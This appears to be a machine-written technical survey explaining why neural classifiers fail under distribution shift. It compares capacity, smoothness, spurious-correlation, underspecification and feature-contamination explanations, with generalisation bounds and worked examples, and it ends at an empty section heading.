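# Why neural classifiers fail under distribution shift

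## Distribution shift and the five explanations

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel" for a photograph. A neural classifier learns to do this from labelled examples and usually does well on new examples of the same kind. It often makes many more errors when the data change, even in ways a person would barely notice, such as when photographs come from another camera or a hospital buys a new scanner. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the classifier later receives.

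Researchers disagree about why errors increase under distribution shift. The classifier may have too much or too little capacity. The function it computes may change too abruptly. It may rely on spurious correlations, meaning cues that went with the label in training but stop doing so afterwards. Training may have left its response to some kinds of change undetermined. Or it may have learned features that were never related to the label. One network can have all five problems at once, so evidence for one explanation doesn't count against the others without a further argument.

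### What training does and leaves out

Most neural classifiers have two parts. An encoder turns the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an internal list of numbers called the representation. A last layer, often called the head, turns the representation into a score for each label. Rajput (2026), in *The Matching Principle*, writes the encoder as $\phi$ and the head as $h$, so the whole classifier is $f(x) = h(\phi(x))$.

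Training needs a measure of how wrong a prediction is. The loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ is small when the classifier gives the correct label $y$ a high score and large when it doesn't. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights so as to minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples, the training risk:

$$\hat R_{\text{train}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

This is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It minimises that average and nothing else. As *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out, the method presumes that later data will come from the same distribution as the training data. The usual check, accuracy on examples held back from training, rests on the same presumption, because those examples are in-distribution (ID) too. Data from some different distribution $Q$ are out-of-distribution (OOD), and the quantity that matters for them is the risk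 after the shift:

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

This is the average loss over data from $Q$. ERM trains on no examples from $Q$, so it can lower $R_Q$ only through what $Q$ shares with the training distribution. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use a stricter measure, the highest value of $R_Q$ over a set of distributions. They add that the set needs some structure, since no model can generalise to an arbitrary distribution.

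### Ways in which data change

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as $P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies shifts by which factor changes. In a covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y \mid x)$ does not. For example, a phone app trained to identify trees from summer photographs may be given a winter photograph of an oak, which looks different but has the same label. In a concept shift (or concept drift), $P(y \mid x)$ changes. For example, readers who have tired of a shop's newsletter may now mark it as spam, even though its wording is the same as last year.

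A third type of shift changes only how common each kind of example is. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) models the training distribution as a mixture of subgroups, $\sum_g \alpha_g P_g$, and the later distribution as $\sum_g \beta_g P_g$, with the same subgroups in new proportions. A voice assistant trained mostly on adult speech meets this kind of shift when it is used in homes with small children. The paper distinguishes four basic forms: an attribute may go with a label only in training, some attribute values may be rare in training, some labels may be rare in training, or some attribute values may be missing from training altogether. Real datasets mix these forms. By the paper's count, Waterbirds, a standard collection of bird photographs with land or water behind the bird, has three of the four. Its largest subgroup makes up 73% of the training set and its smallest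 1.2%.

The types of shift are less distinct than their formulas suggest. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) notes that the usual definitions of a change in $P(y \mid x)$ break down where training and later inputs don't overlap. If winter photographs could never have appeared in the summer data, the data alone can't show whether the relation between photograph and label has stayed the same, so a person has to supply the knowledge that an oak in winter is still an oak.

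### Cows on grass

The standard example is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Most photographs show cows in pastures and camels in deserts. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) describe a developer who wanted a classifier that recognises the animals but gets one that fails on a cow in the desert.

The animal's shape is a core feature, a property that predicts the label in every distribution of interest. The grass is a spurious feature, or shortcut, because it predicts "cow" in training but less well, or in reverse, after a shift to cows on sand. Suppose the training photographs range in colour tint from neutral to warm, with the same distribution for cows and camels, and a later camera produces a cool tint. Tint is a background feature, meaning that it is unrelated to the label in training and may change under the shift.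 Grass is in the background of the picture but is not a background feature in this sense, because it is correlated with the label in training. The term "nuisance feature" covers both spurious and background features.

Yang and colleagues show how such properties enter the best possible prediction. With $x_{\text{core}}$ for the core features and $a$ for an attribute such as grass or tint, Bayes' theorem gives

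$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

The first factor is the evidence from the animal itself, the middle factor is what the attribute adds once the core features are known, and the last is how common the label is. For grass and the label "cow", the middle factor exceeds 1 when the shape leaves some doubt, as with a distant or half-hidden animal. For tint it equals 1, and Yang and colleagues call such attributes benign. The ideal predictor ignores them, but a network trained by gradient descent may not, and one of the five explanations depends on whether it does.

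### The explanations stated

Capacity is how rich a set of functions a model can fit, and researchers often approximate it by the number of parameters. A model with too little capacity may be unable to represent the shape of a cow and rely on patches of green instead. An overparameterised model has more parameters than it needs to fit every training example. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), such a model may memorise the few cows on sand one by one and use the grass for all the others. Either too little or too much capacity could therefore explain a failure. However, *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) derives a theoretical result that models that learn a task from examples in their prompt can tolerate a shift that grows with the square root of their capacity.

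The smoothness of a function can be measured by its Lipschitz constant $L$, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If $L$ is large, a slight alteration to a photograph may flip the label. A 2018 theorem by Shen and colleagues, restated in *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions* (2025), bounds the error after a shift by three terms: the error before it, a term that grows with $L$ times the distance between the two distributions, and the combined error of the best single function for both. But a very smooth function may not fit the data, and *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) notes that a bound of this form might therefore be U-shaped in $L$. Smoothness is also related to capacity. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) cite proofs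 that, under certain assumptions, a network needs extra parameters to fit its training data with a small $L$.

The spurious-correlation explanation is the most familiar. ERM minimizes training loss, and attending to the grass lowers that loss, so the classifier learns to attend to it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* goes on to call the later collapse inevitable, which is too strong. In the two-coordinate model of *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026), a classifier can give some weight to a shortcut, lose some of its margin in output score when the correlation weakens or flips, and still get the labels right because the core feature outweighs the shortcut. We therefore need separate evidence that a classifier is drawn to a shortcut, that it adopts the shortcut as its rule, and that it fails after the shift.

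*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives an example of an unconstrained direction, a direction along which the classifier's sensitivity can change without changing the training loss. Suppose that the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph of a cat or a dog. One rule is "name the animal". Another is "name the animal if the pixel is red, and the other animal if it is yellow". Both fit the training data perfectly, so the training loss doesn't distinguish between them, but they give opposite answers whenever the pixel is yellow. Melamed and colleagues supply a mechanism for simple networks: gradient descent never changes the weights along a direction absent from the data, so those weights keep their random initial values.

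Zhang and colleagues propose the last explanation, feature contamination. Neurons tend to respond more strongly to one class than to the other. When an update strengthens a neuron's response to the shape of a cow, it averages over the photographs in which the neuron was active, so it also strengthens the response to other features of those photographs, such as tint. The network therefore learns tint even though tint doesn't predict the class. When tint later moves outside its training range, it disrupts neurons that also carry the core feature.

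Grass, the red pixel and tint relate differently to the training loss. Using the grass lowers the loss, while reacting to a yellow pixel does not change it. Tint does not improve prediction, but the classifier learns to use it because of how gradient descent works. Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, draws part of this distinction by limiting his theorem to nuisances that add information about the label. The loss forces the encoder to stay sensitive only to those nuisances.

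### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out what each explanation implies, taken alone, about errors after a shift.

| Explanation | Larger model | Training data without the feature–label correlation | Data move along a direction with no variation in training | New random seed, all else equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Fewer errors if the model was too small, more if it was too large | *No prediction* | *No prediction* | *No prediction* |
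| Lack of smoothness | *No prediction* | *No prediction* | More errors possible the larger the Lipschitz constant and the longer the move, whatever the direction | *No prediction* |
| Spurious correlations | *No prediction* | Fewer errors when that feature shifts | *No prediction* | Same errors in every run if the shortcut adds information to the core features; otherwise *no prediction* |
| Unconstrained directions | *No prediction* | No improvement for shifts along directions that still don't vary | More errors if the leftover sensitivity is large | Runs with equal ID accuracy differ on shifted data |
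| Learning of background features | *No prediction* | Errors from background features remain | *No prediction* | Errors in every run |

Much of the table is empty, and results can neither support nor refute an explanation where its cell is empty. The capacity explanation is also hard to test, because it fits either outcome unless someone says beforehand whether the model is too small or too large. Combining explanations fills several of the empty cells, but the resulting predictions depend on extra facts. For example, the smoothness explanation predicts that a larger model will make fewer errors only if the larger model is also smoother.

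The correlation between animal and background can be removed from the training data in different ways. One is to add cows on sand and camels on grass until the background no longer predicts the animal. Another is to cut out every animal and paste it onto plain grey. This also removes the correlation, but because the background no longer varies, training does not constrain how the classifier responds to grass. A failure that persists after training on the grey images is therefore poor evidence against the spurious-correlation explanation.

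The column on random seeds follows an argument in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). If the best predictor for the training data has to use a shortcut, two models trained identically except for the seed should show the same defects. If many predictors do equally well, which the paper calls underspecification, the two models may behave differently after a shift even though they are equally accurate before it. The paper uses this variation across seeds to detect underspecification. The shortcut cell carries a condition because, when the animal's shape alone determines the label, a rule based on shape and a rule that also relies partly on grass can do equally well in training, and which one a model learns may depend on the seed.

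### The meanings of "spurious"

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that arises from chance or a third variable rather than a causal relationship. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) uses the term in roughly this sense, but most machine learning research doesn't. Bell and Wang examined 287 papers on the subject and found causal definitions in only 12. Far more often, researchers objected to a correlation because it fails to hold on new data (126 papers), it is irrelevant to the task (104), relying on it does harm (80), or a person wouldn't use it (53). Many papers gave more than one of these reasons.

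A correlation can be spurious in one of these senses but not in another. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. A statistician would call the correlation spurious, but a model that predicted the tides from the brightness might do reasonably well. Which features are relevant also depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* observes that if the aim were to sort birds by habitat, the water behind the bird would be the relevant feature and the bird itself the shortcut.

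One might hope that formal definitions would end the confusion. They disagree about the very photograph described above.

- *UNMASK* (2026) counts any attribute whose presence changes the probability of a label in the training data. Read literally, that includes a cow's horns.
- *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) counts features whose distribution, given the label, differs between training and test. Tint then qualifies, although it never predicted anything, and feature contamination becomes a kind of spurious correlation by definition.
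- *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) requires that the feature carry information in training that the core feature lacks. If shape already settles the label, grass drops out.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) comes closest to the definition used here, describing spurious features as patterns that predict the label in training but are irrelevant to the target function. From here on, a spurious feature is a property that predicts the label in training but predicts it less well, or in reverse, after the shift. Grass is spurious under this definition whether or not shape would have been enough to predict the label, and tint is not. The term implies nothing about causes, but it does imply a particular shift, since a feature that misleads in the desert may be reliable in the next valley. Bell and Wang fairly complain that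 researchers who appeal to generalisation rarely specify which data they mean.

### What kinds of evidence can settle

A theorem can show that a mechanism must operate under certain assumptions, but not that a real network meets them. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) warns that a robustness guarantee may presuppose a kind of perturbation that natural shifts don't imply. An upper bound on error can guarantee success when it is small, but it can't establish failure when it is large. The classic bounds of Ben-David and colleagues include a term that measures how well the model class can tell the two distributions apart. Aaronson and colleagues observe that this term can reach its maximum when a single irrelevant pixel changes, which makes the bound uninformative even though nobody seriously expects a practical system to fail in that case.

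To plant a shortcut, an experimenter adds a clue to the training data, controls how often it goes with the label, and later removes or reverses it. Since the experimenter knows which feature was planted, the result shows directly whether the network uses the clue. The experiment can't show how often clues of similar strength occur in ordinary data.

Experiments that change one part of training can show that the change affected errors, but it is harder to tell which explanation accounts for the effect. For example, adding random noise to the inputs penalises sensitivity in every direction, as Rajput recalls from classical work. This both smooths the function and constrains directions that the data had left open, so a fall in errors would support both explanations. Penalising sensitivity only in chosen directions could separate them, because the choice of directions should matter much more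 if unconstrained directions cause the errors than if a lack of overall smoothness does.

Comparing many trained models shows whether a pattern extends beyond one architecture. For example, it can show whether some models have effective robustness, meaning higher OOD accuracy than is usual for their ID accuracy. But models differ in many ways at once. A larger model has often been trained on more data, so we can't tell from the comparison alone whether size or data helped.

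Natural shifts show that the errors occur in use and how large they are, but they don't separate causes well, since the light, the animals and the habits of the people who label the pictures may all change together. D'Amour and colleagues describe a method that separates causes better, called contrastive evaluation, which changes one thing in a single input and compares the outputs. If a classifier changes its label for a cow to "camel" when someone pastes the cow onto sand, it is responding to the ground. Another experiment is needed to tell whether the training loss favoured that response or merely failed to prevent it.

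## Theory of capacity and smoothness

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved the best-known bound relating a classifier's error after a distribution shift to its error before. The bound applies to problems with two labels, any pair of distributions and any fixed class $\mathcal F$ of classifiers, such as all the functions that one network can compute as its weights vary. Capacity enters through the choice of $\mathcal F$. The bound does not show that too much capacity always causes errors after a shift, but it does give a reason to worry about too little.

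### Capacity in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues

Write $\mathrm{err}_P(f)$ for the probability that $f$ mislabels an example from the training distribution $P$, and $\mathrm{err}_Q(f)$ for the same probability after the shift. Write $D_P(f,f')$ for the probability that two classifiers disagree on an input from $P$. The proof uses a divergence between the distributions,

$$\mathrm{div}(P,Q) = 2 \sup_{f,f' \in \mathcal F} \left| D_P(f,f') - D_Q(f,f') \right|,$$

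which is large when some pair of classifiers in the class agree on one distribution and disagree on the other. It also uses the joint error $\lambda$, the smallest value of $\mathrm{err}_P(f) + \mathrm{err}_Q(f)$ in the class. Call the classifier that attains it $f^*$.

Now take any $f$ in the class. Whenever $f$ mislabels an input, either $f^*$ mislabels it too or the two disagree. Replacing $Q$ by $P$ changes their rate of disagreement by at most half the divergence. And they can disagree on an input from $P$ only if one of them is wrong about it. In symbols,

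$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{err}_Q(f) &\le \mathrm{err}_Q(f^*) + D_Q(f,f^*) \\
&\le \mathrm{err}_Q(f^*) + D_P(f,f^*) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{div}(P,Q) \\
&\le \mathrm{err}_P(f) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{div}(P,Q) + \lambda .
\end{aligned}$$

Adding functions to the class can't lower the divergence, because the supremum then runs over more pairs. It also can't raise the joint error, because the minimum runs over more candidates. The bound can therefore fall and then rise as capacity grows. Suppose a classifier's error before the shift is 0.02 whichever class is used. A small class with half-divergence 0.1 and joint error 0.3 gives a bound of 0.02 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.42. A larger class might have 0.2 and 0.02, which gives 0.24, and a much larger one 0.6 and 0.01, which gives 0.63. The classifier's error after the shift may not rise with the bound, since the supremum covers every pair in the class and training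 produces only one classifier.

Too little capacity can guarantee a large error after the shift. Since $\lambda$ is the minimum joint error, every classifier in the class satisfies $\mathrm{err}_Q(f) \ge \lambda - \mathrm{err}_P(f)$. In the small class above, any classifier with an error of 0.02 before the shift must have an error of at least 0.28 after it. A large joint error also arises when the same input has different labels before and after the shift, and adding capacity doesn't fix that.

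For real networks, the upper bound is nearly always uninformative. In the earlier example of cats and dogs with a red pixel, suppose that the pixel is always yellow after the shift, and that a network can compute both the rule that names the animal and a rule that reverses that answer when the pixel is yellow. The two rules always agree before the shift and always disagree after it, so half the divergence is 1. The bound then allows every prediction to be wrong, even though the first rule makes no mistakes and $\lambda$ is therefore 0. The bound is similarly uninformative if some function in the class can tell which of two cameras took a photograph.

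Estimating the divergence makes things worse. With $m$ unlabelled examples from each distribution, the theorem adds a term

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure and $v$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. With $v = 1{,}000$ and $m = 100{,}000$ the term is about 2, although no error rate exceeds 1. Modern networks have far larger VC dimensions than that.

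### Counting features instead of functions

The divergence includes disagreements about features that neither the learned rule nor the true rule uses. Aaronson and colleagues avoid this by restricting attention to sparse rules, which depend on at most $k$ of the $d$ input features. They assume that the true rule is sparse and that the learner picks a sparse rule that fits all $n$ training examples, where

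$$n \ge C\,\frac{v_k + k \log d}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant and $v_k$ is the VC dimension of the rules that use a fixed set of $k$ features. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned rule then has error at most $\varepsilon$ on every distribution $Q$ that preserves the joint distribution of the features that the learned rule or the true rule uses. All other features may change arbitrarily. They affect neither rule, so the probability that the rules disagree is the same under $Q$ as under $P$.

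The $k \log d$ term comes from having to search for the relevant features, and it is small because $\log d$ is only about 12 even for an image with 150,000 input values. A second version of the theorem allows the relevant features to shift too, provided that events that are common after the shift were not too rare before it. Specifically, every event with probability at least $\varepsilon$ under $Q$ must have had at least $r$ times that probability under $P$. The number of examples needed then grows roughly as $1/r$.

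The protection this gives depends on the learned rule. If "animal" is itself an input feature and $k = 1$, the rule that flips its answer when a yellow pixel is present is excluded because it uses two features. If $k = 2$, the rule is allowed, but its guarantee covers only shifts in which the pixel keeps its training distribution. Grass is a bigger problem because, if every training cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, "green means cow" is as sparse as any rule about the animal. If a learner picks that rule, the guarantee doesn't cover the desert, where the ground has a different distribution than in training.

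The theorem is hard to apply to image networks because they usually respond to all the pixels, so $k$ equals $d$ and the condition allows no change in the inputs. Aaronson and colleagues therefore also study rules that depend only on the projection of the input onto $k$ directions, which is closer to what the first layer of a network computes. For such rules, the number of training examples needed for the search can grow in proportion to $d$ instead of $\log d$, because even $k = 1$ includes every linear classifier through the origin.

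Another test of the idea used census data and logistic regression instead of a neural network. The model was trained on Californians to predict whether a person earned more than \$50,000, then tested on Texans. An L1 penalty, which pushes coefficients to exactly zero, controlled how many of the 711 columns the model used. Balanced accuracy in Texas peaked at 0.868 with about 101 columns and fell to 0.773 with about 702. On held-out Californians it hardly changed, from 0.875 to 0.876, so validation on them would not have revealed the drop.

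Excess capacity seems to explain this result, but weakening the penalty also changed other things. The denser models used columns whose distributions differed more between the two states, which would also cause errors if those columns were spurious features. A weaker penalty also lets the coefficients grow, which makes a linear model less smooth.

### Simplicity as a way to choose between rules

*Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (Ge, Wang et al., 2025) uses a penalty on the parameters instead of a count of features. The model has $p$ parameters $\beta$, and some setting $\beta^*$ gives the true relation between inputs and labels. Only the input distribution shifts. Several settings minimise the risk under $P$ but predict differently under $Q$. The learner minimises the training loss plus a multiple of a simplicity penalty $\Omega(\beta)$, such as the sum of the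 squared weights.

The central assumption is that, of all the settings that are optimal under $P$, the true one has the lowest penalty, by a gap of at least $\Delta$. Given that, and enough examples, the excess risk after the shift is at most of order

$$\frac{\log n}{n}\left( \mathrm{Tr}(I_Q I_P^{-1}) + \frac{B^2}{\Delta^2}\left\| I_Q^{1/2} I_P^{-1} \nabla\Omega(\beta^*) \right\|^2 \right),$$

where $B$ measures the sampling noise in the loss. The matrices $I_P$ and $I_Q$ record how strongly the average loss curves around $\beta^*$ under each distribution. If nothing shifts, the trace is simply $p$. Suppose instead that there are two parameters, that the curvature under $Q$ is 1 for both, and that under $P$ it is 1 for one and 0.01 for the other. The trace is then $1 + 100 = 101$, because training says little about a parameter that matters a good deal later. The second term grows as the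 gap shrinks, and halving $\Delta$ quadruples it.

A second theorem is meant for solutions that form a continuous surface, as they do in overparameterised networks, where no fixed gap exists. It replaces the gap with the condition that a solution whose penalty exceeds the minimum by a small amount $s$ must lie within $s^\tau$ of $\beta^*$, with $\tau \ge 9$. But the theorem also assumes that the penalty is smooth, so at a short distance $t$ from $\beta^*$ the penalty exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times $t$. The condition then requires $t \le (\text{constant} \times t)^9$, which is false for small $t$. So no continuous surface of solutions around $\beta^*$ can satisfy the condition, which leaves only the first theorem, for isolated solutions.

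Even the first theorem doesn't describe ordinary networks. It requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction around each solution, but an overparameterised network's loss is flat in some directions. Swapping two hidden neurons also changes the parameters without changing the predictions or the penalty, so the gap is zero. Ge and colleagues discuss this kind of symmetry with a different example, and expect that treating equivalent settings as one would handle it.

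A penalty on large weights favours the true rule only if that rule needs smaller weights than the alternatives. Ge and colleagues trained a small network to copy its input, using points near four corners of a cube, and it also copied correctly near the other four. They then trained other networks to copy near the first four corners and do something else near the rest, and these all had larger weights. But copying is about as simple as a task can be. If every cow in the training images stands on grass, a rule based on colour may well need smaller weights than one based on shape, and the same penalty would then favour the colour rule.

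### When extra parameters help

Extra parameters can reduce a model's error after a shift, although results about sparsity and simplicity make large models sound risky. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) found a setting where this happens in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*. Their model is a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay at their random initial values. Training adjusts only the last layer, by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The inputs are Gaussian, their covariance matrix changes after training, and the target is a linear function of the input plus noise.

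The setting is specific enough that the error can be calculated exactly in the limit where the numbers of examples, input dimensions and hidden neurons all grow in proportion. As the hidden layer widens, the error rises to a peak where the model has just enough neurons to fit every training example, and then falls. Past the peak, with the ridge penalty at zero, neither the variance of the predictions nor the extra error due to a harder shift grows with width. A shift is harder, roughly, when it moves variance from directions in which the training inputs varied a lot to directions in which they varied little. The results need some conditions on scale, which hold if the shift leaves the overall scale of the inputs unchanged.

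The calculation also shows that out-of-distribution error is a linear function of in-distribution error as width varies past the peak, with a slope of at least 1 for harder shifts. Comparisons of real image classifiers have found similar linear relationships, but they match the theory only qualitatively.

*Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) studies linear models that fit the training data exactly with the smallest possible weights. It separates a few high-variance directions in the data, which carry the signal, from a long tail of low-variance ones. Spreading the tail over more dimensions lets the model tolerate a larger increase in variance there, but does not affect how well it handles shifts in the signal directions.

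The benefit is therefore real but partial. In Tripuraneni and colleagues' model, the first layer stays fixed and one linear rule holds throughout, so no shortcut competes with a core feature. Their result is thus compatible with experiments in which larger networks rely more on planted shortcuts.

### What a small Lipschitz constant guarantees

Let a classifier choose between two labels by the sign of a score $g(x)$, and let $g$ have Lipschitz constant $L$. Its margin in output score at $x$ is $m = |g(x)|$. To change the label, the score has to reach zero, so it must change by at least $m$. Moving the input a distance $r$ changes the score by at most $Lr$. Hence the label cannot change unless

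$$r \ge \frac{m}{L}.$$

With a margin of $m = 2$ and $L = 0.5$, the input has to move at least 4 units before the predicted label can change. The same argument works for more than two labels if $m$ is the top score minus the second-highest score and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of that difference.

$L$ is meaningful only relative to the margin $m$. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Price of Robustness* that multiplying a score function by any positive number leaves every prediction unchanged. Multiplying by ten makes both $L$ and $m$ ten times as large, so the distance $m/L$ stays the same.

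This argument needs no assumptions about the data, and it is conclusive where it applies. Changing a pixel from red to yellow raises its green value from 0 to 1, which moves the image a distance of 1. If a classifier's prediction is guaranteed not to change within a distance of 4, that pixel alone can't switch the prediction from cat to dog, even though the training data never constrained how the classifier responds to the pixel's color. Smoothness can therefore protect against changes along an unconstrained direction, if they are smaller than the guaranteed distance.

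Most natural shifts move an input a long way. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Brightening each of them by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the photograph by about 19 units. People would barely notice the change, but it is far beyond a guaranteed distance of 4, so the argument does not rule out a change of label.

$L$ also does not indicate which direction matters. Suppose that $a$ measures how cow-like the animal's shape is and $b$ measures how grassy the ground is. The scores $g_1 = 0.5a$ and $g_2 = 0.5b$ both have $L = 0.5$. For a cow in a pasture with $a = b = 4$, both have a margin of 2 and a guaranteed distance of 4. If the cow is moved to sand, so that $b$ falls to $-4$, the input moves 8 units. The score $g_1$ is unchanged, but $g_2$ gives the wrong label because it relies entirely on a shortcut, although it is as smooth as $g_1$.

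### Smooth fitting needs many parameters

Smoothness isn't free. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model needs many parameters to fit noisy data smoothly. If a function $f$ from a class with $p$ parameters fits $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions with a mean squared error at least $\varepsilon$ below the noise level $\sigma^2$, then with high probability

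$$L \ge c\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, with $c$ a constant. Take 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, the size of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. Ignoring constants, a model with one parameter per image has $L$ of at least $\sqrt{784} = 28$. Only at about 47 million parameters, or $nd$, does the lower bound come down to 1.

The theorem rests on three assumptions.

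- The labels contain some noise that the inputs don't explain.
- The function depends smoothly on its parameters, whose size grows at most polynomially with $n$ and $d$.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of distributions that do. This means that any smooth function of a random input is very likely to be close to its average value. High-dimensional Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres have this property.

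The proof relies mainly on the third assumption. Suppose the labels are random, $+1$ or $-1$, and fix one function with Lipschitz constant $L$. Isoperimetry prevents the function from taking both values on large sets of inputs, so at least one value occurs with probability below about $e^{-d/L^2}$. The function therefore fits all $n$ labels with probability below about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A class with $p$ parameters behaves roughly like a collection of $e^p$ separate functions. The chance that any of them fits is at most about $e^{p - nd/L^2}$, which is negligible unless $L$ is at least of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

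Bubeck and Sellke also showed that the bound is essentially the best possible. Placing a smooth bump of the right height around each training point takes $n(d+1)$ parameters and keeps $L$ constant.

The law can fail when the parameters are unbounded, as Bubeck and Sellke showed by constructing three-layer networks that violate it. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that the law still holds for two-layer networks with ReLU or other piecewise-linear activations, even if their weights are unbounded. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, for models with bounded parameters, and *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) treats inputs with log-concave densities, a family that includes the Gaussian.

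It's hard to say what the law implies for real networks, because nobody knows the right value of $d$. Images occupy a small part of pixel space, so their effective dimension is well below the number of pixels. Using values of $d$ between 15 and 150 for MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust network needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments, robust accuracy jumped at about 200,000 parameters and was still improving at 3 million. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, well above what robustly trained networks had at the time. They call these comparisons highly speculative.

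### Stable classifiers

The law as stated concerns scores and squared error, and rescaling can change a score's Lipschitz constant without changing any label. von Berg and colleagues therefore proved a version for the labels themselves. They define a classifier's stability as the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label, which is an average margin in input distance. They assume isoperimetry again, and also that even the best classifier in the class has some error. If $f$ nevertheless gets its training error at least $\varepsilon$ below that minimum, then in high dimensions its stability is at most of order

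$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}.$$

For a finite class, $p$ is the logarithm of the number of classifiers, and for networks with smooth score functions it is the number of parameters. For these networks, the theorem limits the average of $m/L$. With $p = n$ and $d = 784$, and ignoring $\varepsilon$ and the constants, the limit is about 0.04. The model needs on the order of $nd$ parameters to reach a stability that doesn't shrink with the dimension.

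von Berg and colleagues also trained networks of different widths on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, until they fitted at least 99% of the training examples. Wider networks were more stable. On CIFAR-10 stability rose along with test accuracy, which was only about 50% for the fully connected networks, so these were not good classifiers to begin with.

Both theorems give a necessary condition for smoothness, so a network with $nd$ parameters may still be rough, depending on how it is trained. von Berg and colleagues cite a proof that enough parameters produce smoothness in one simplified model of neural networks but not in random-feature regression. Tripuraneni and colleagues proved that extra parameters reduce OOD error in random-feature regression, so the improvement there probably doesn't come from smoothness.

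The link to distribution shift is also indirect because, as von Berg and colleagues acknowledge, neither theorem bounds OOD error. Stability is an average, so it can be high even when some inputs lie close to the boundary. If 95% of inputs lie 4 units from the boundary and 5% lie 0.1 units from it, the stability is about 3.8, but a small shift could change the predicted label of every input in the smaller group.

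### A bound from sharpness

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, do bound the OOD risk. They divide the space of examples into $K$ cells and let $e$ be the most that the loss varies within any cell. If the loss never exceeds $M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R_Q(f) \le \hat R_{\text{train}}(f) + M\,\mathrm{dist}_K + 2e + 3M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

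The distance $\mathrm{dist}_K$ sums, over the cells, the absolute difference between each cell's share of the training set and its share of a sample from $Q$. A shift that moves every example within its own cell leaves this distance at zero. The bound does not include the number of parameters, whereas older bounds grow with model size.

Sharpness comes in through $e$. Zou and colleagues define sharpness as the squared length of the weight vector times the sum of the curvatures of the training loss in all weight directions. In a linear score $w \cdot x$, increasing every weight by 1% has the same effect as increasing every input by 1%, so one may hope that a loss that is flat with respect to the weights is also flat with respect to the inputs. Zou and colleagues prove a bound on $e$ in terms of sharpness for networks with one hidden layer, fixed random first-layer weights and a convex loss.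 They also assume that the loss behaves regularly inside each cell and that the worst-fitted training example there lies near a point of minimum loss.

The full bound is not informative even in the paper's own synthetic experiment. With $K = 1{,}000$ cells and $n = 500$ examples, the last term alone is about $5M$, five times the largest possible loss. Reducing that term to $M$ would take roughly 12,500 examples. Using fewer cells would also shrink it, but the loss could vary more within each larger cell, so $e$ would grow.

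One experiment used to link flat minima to robustness under distribution shift has another possible explanation. Ridge regressions were fitted to data from a linear rule, and the rule was then gradually rotated. A stronger penalty gave a flatter minimum, and the loss rose less as the rule turned. But a stronger penalty also shrinks the predictions towards zero, which may explain the result. A model that always predicted zero would show no rise at all, because rotating the rule doesn't change the average size of the rule's outputs. In another experiment, flatter networks recognised rotated digits more accurately, but a correlation across a few training methods doesn't show that flatness was the cause.

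### Where capacity and smoothness conflict

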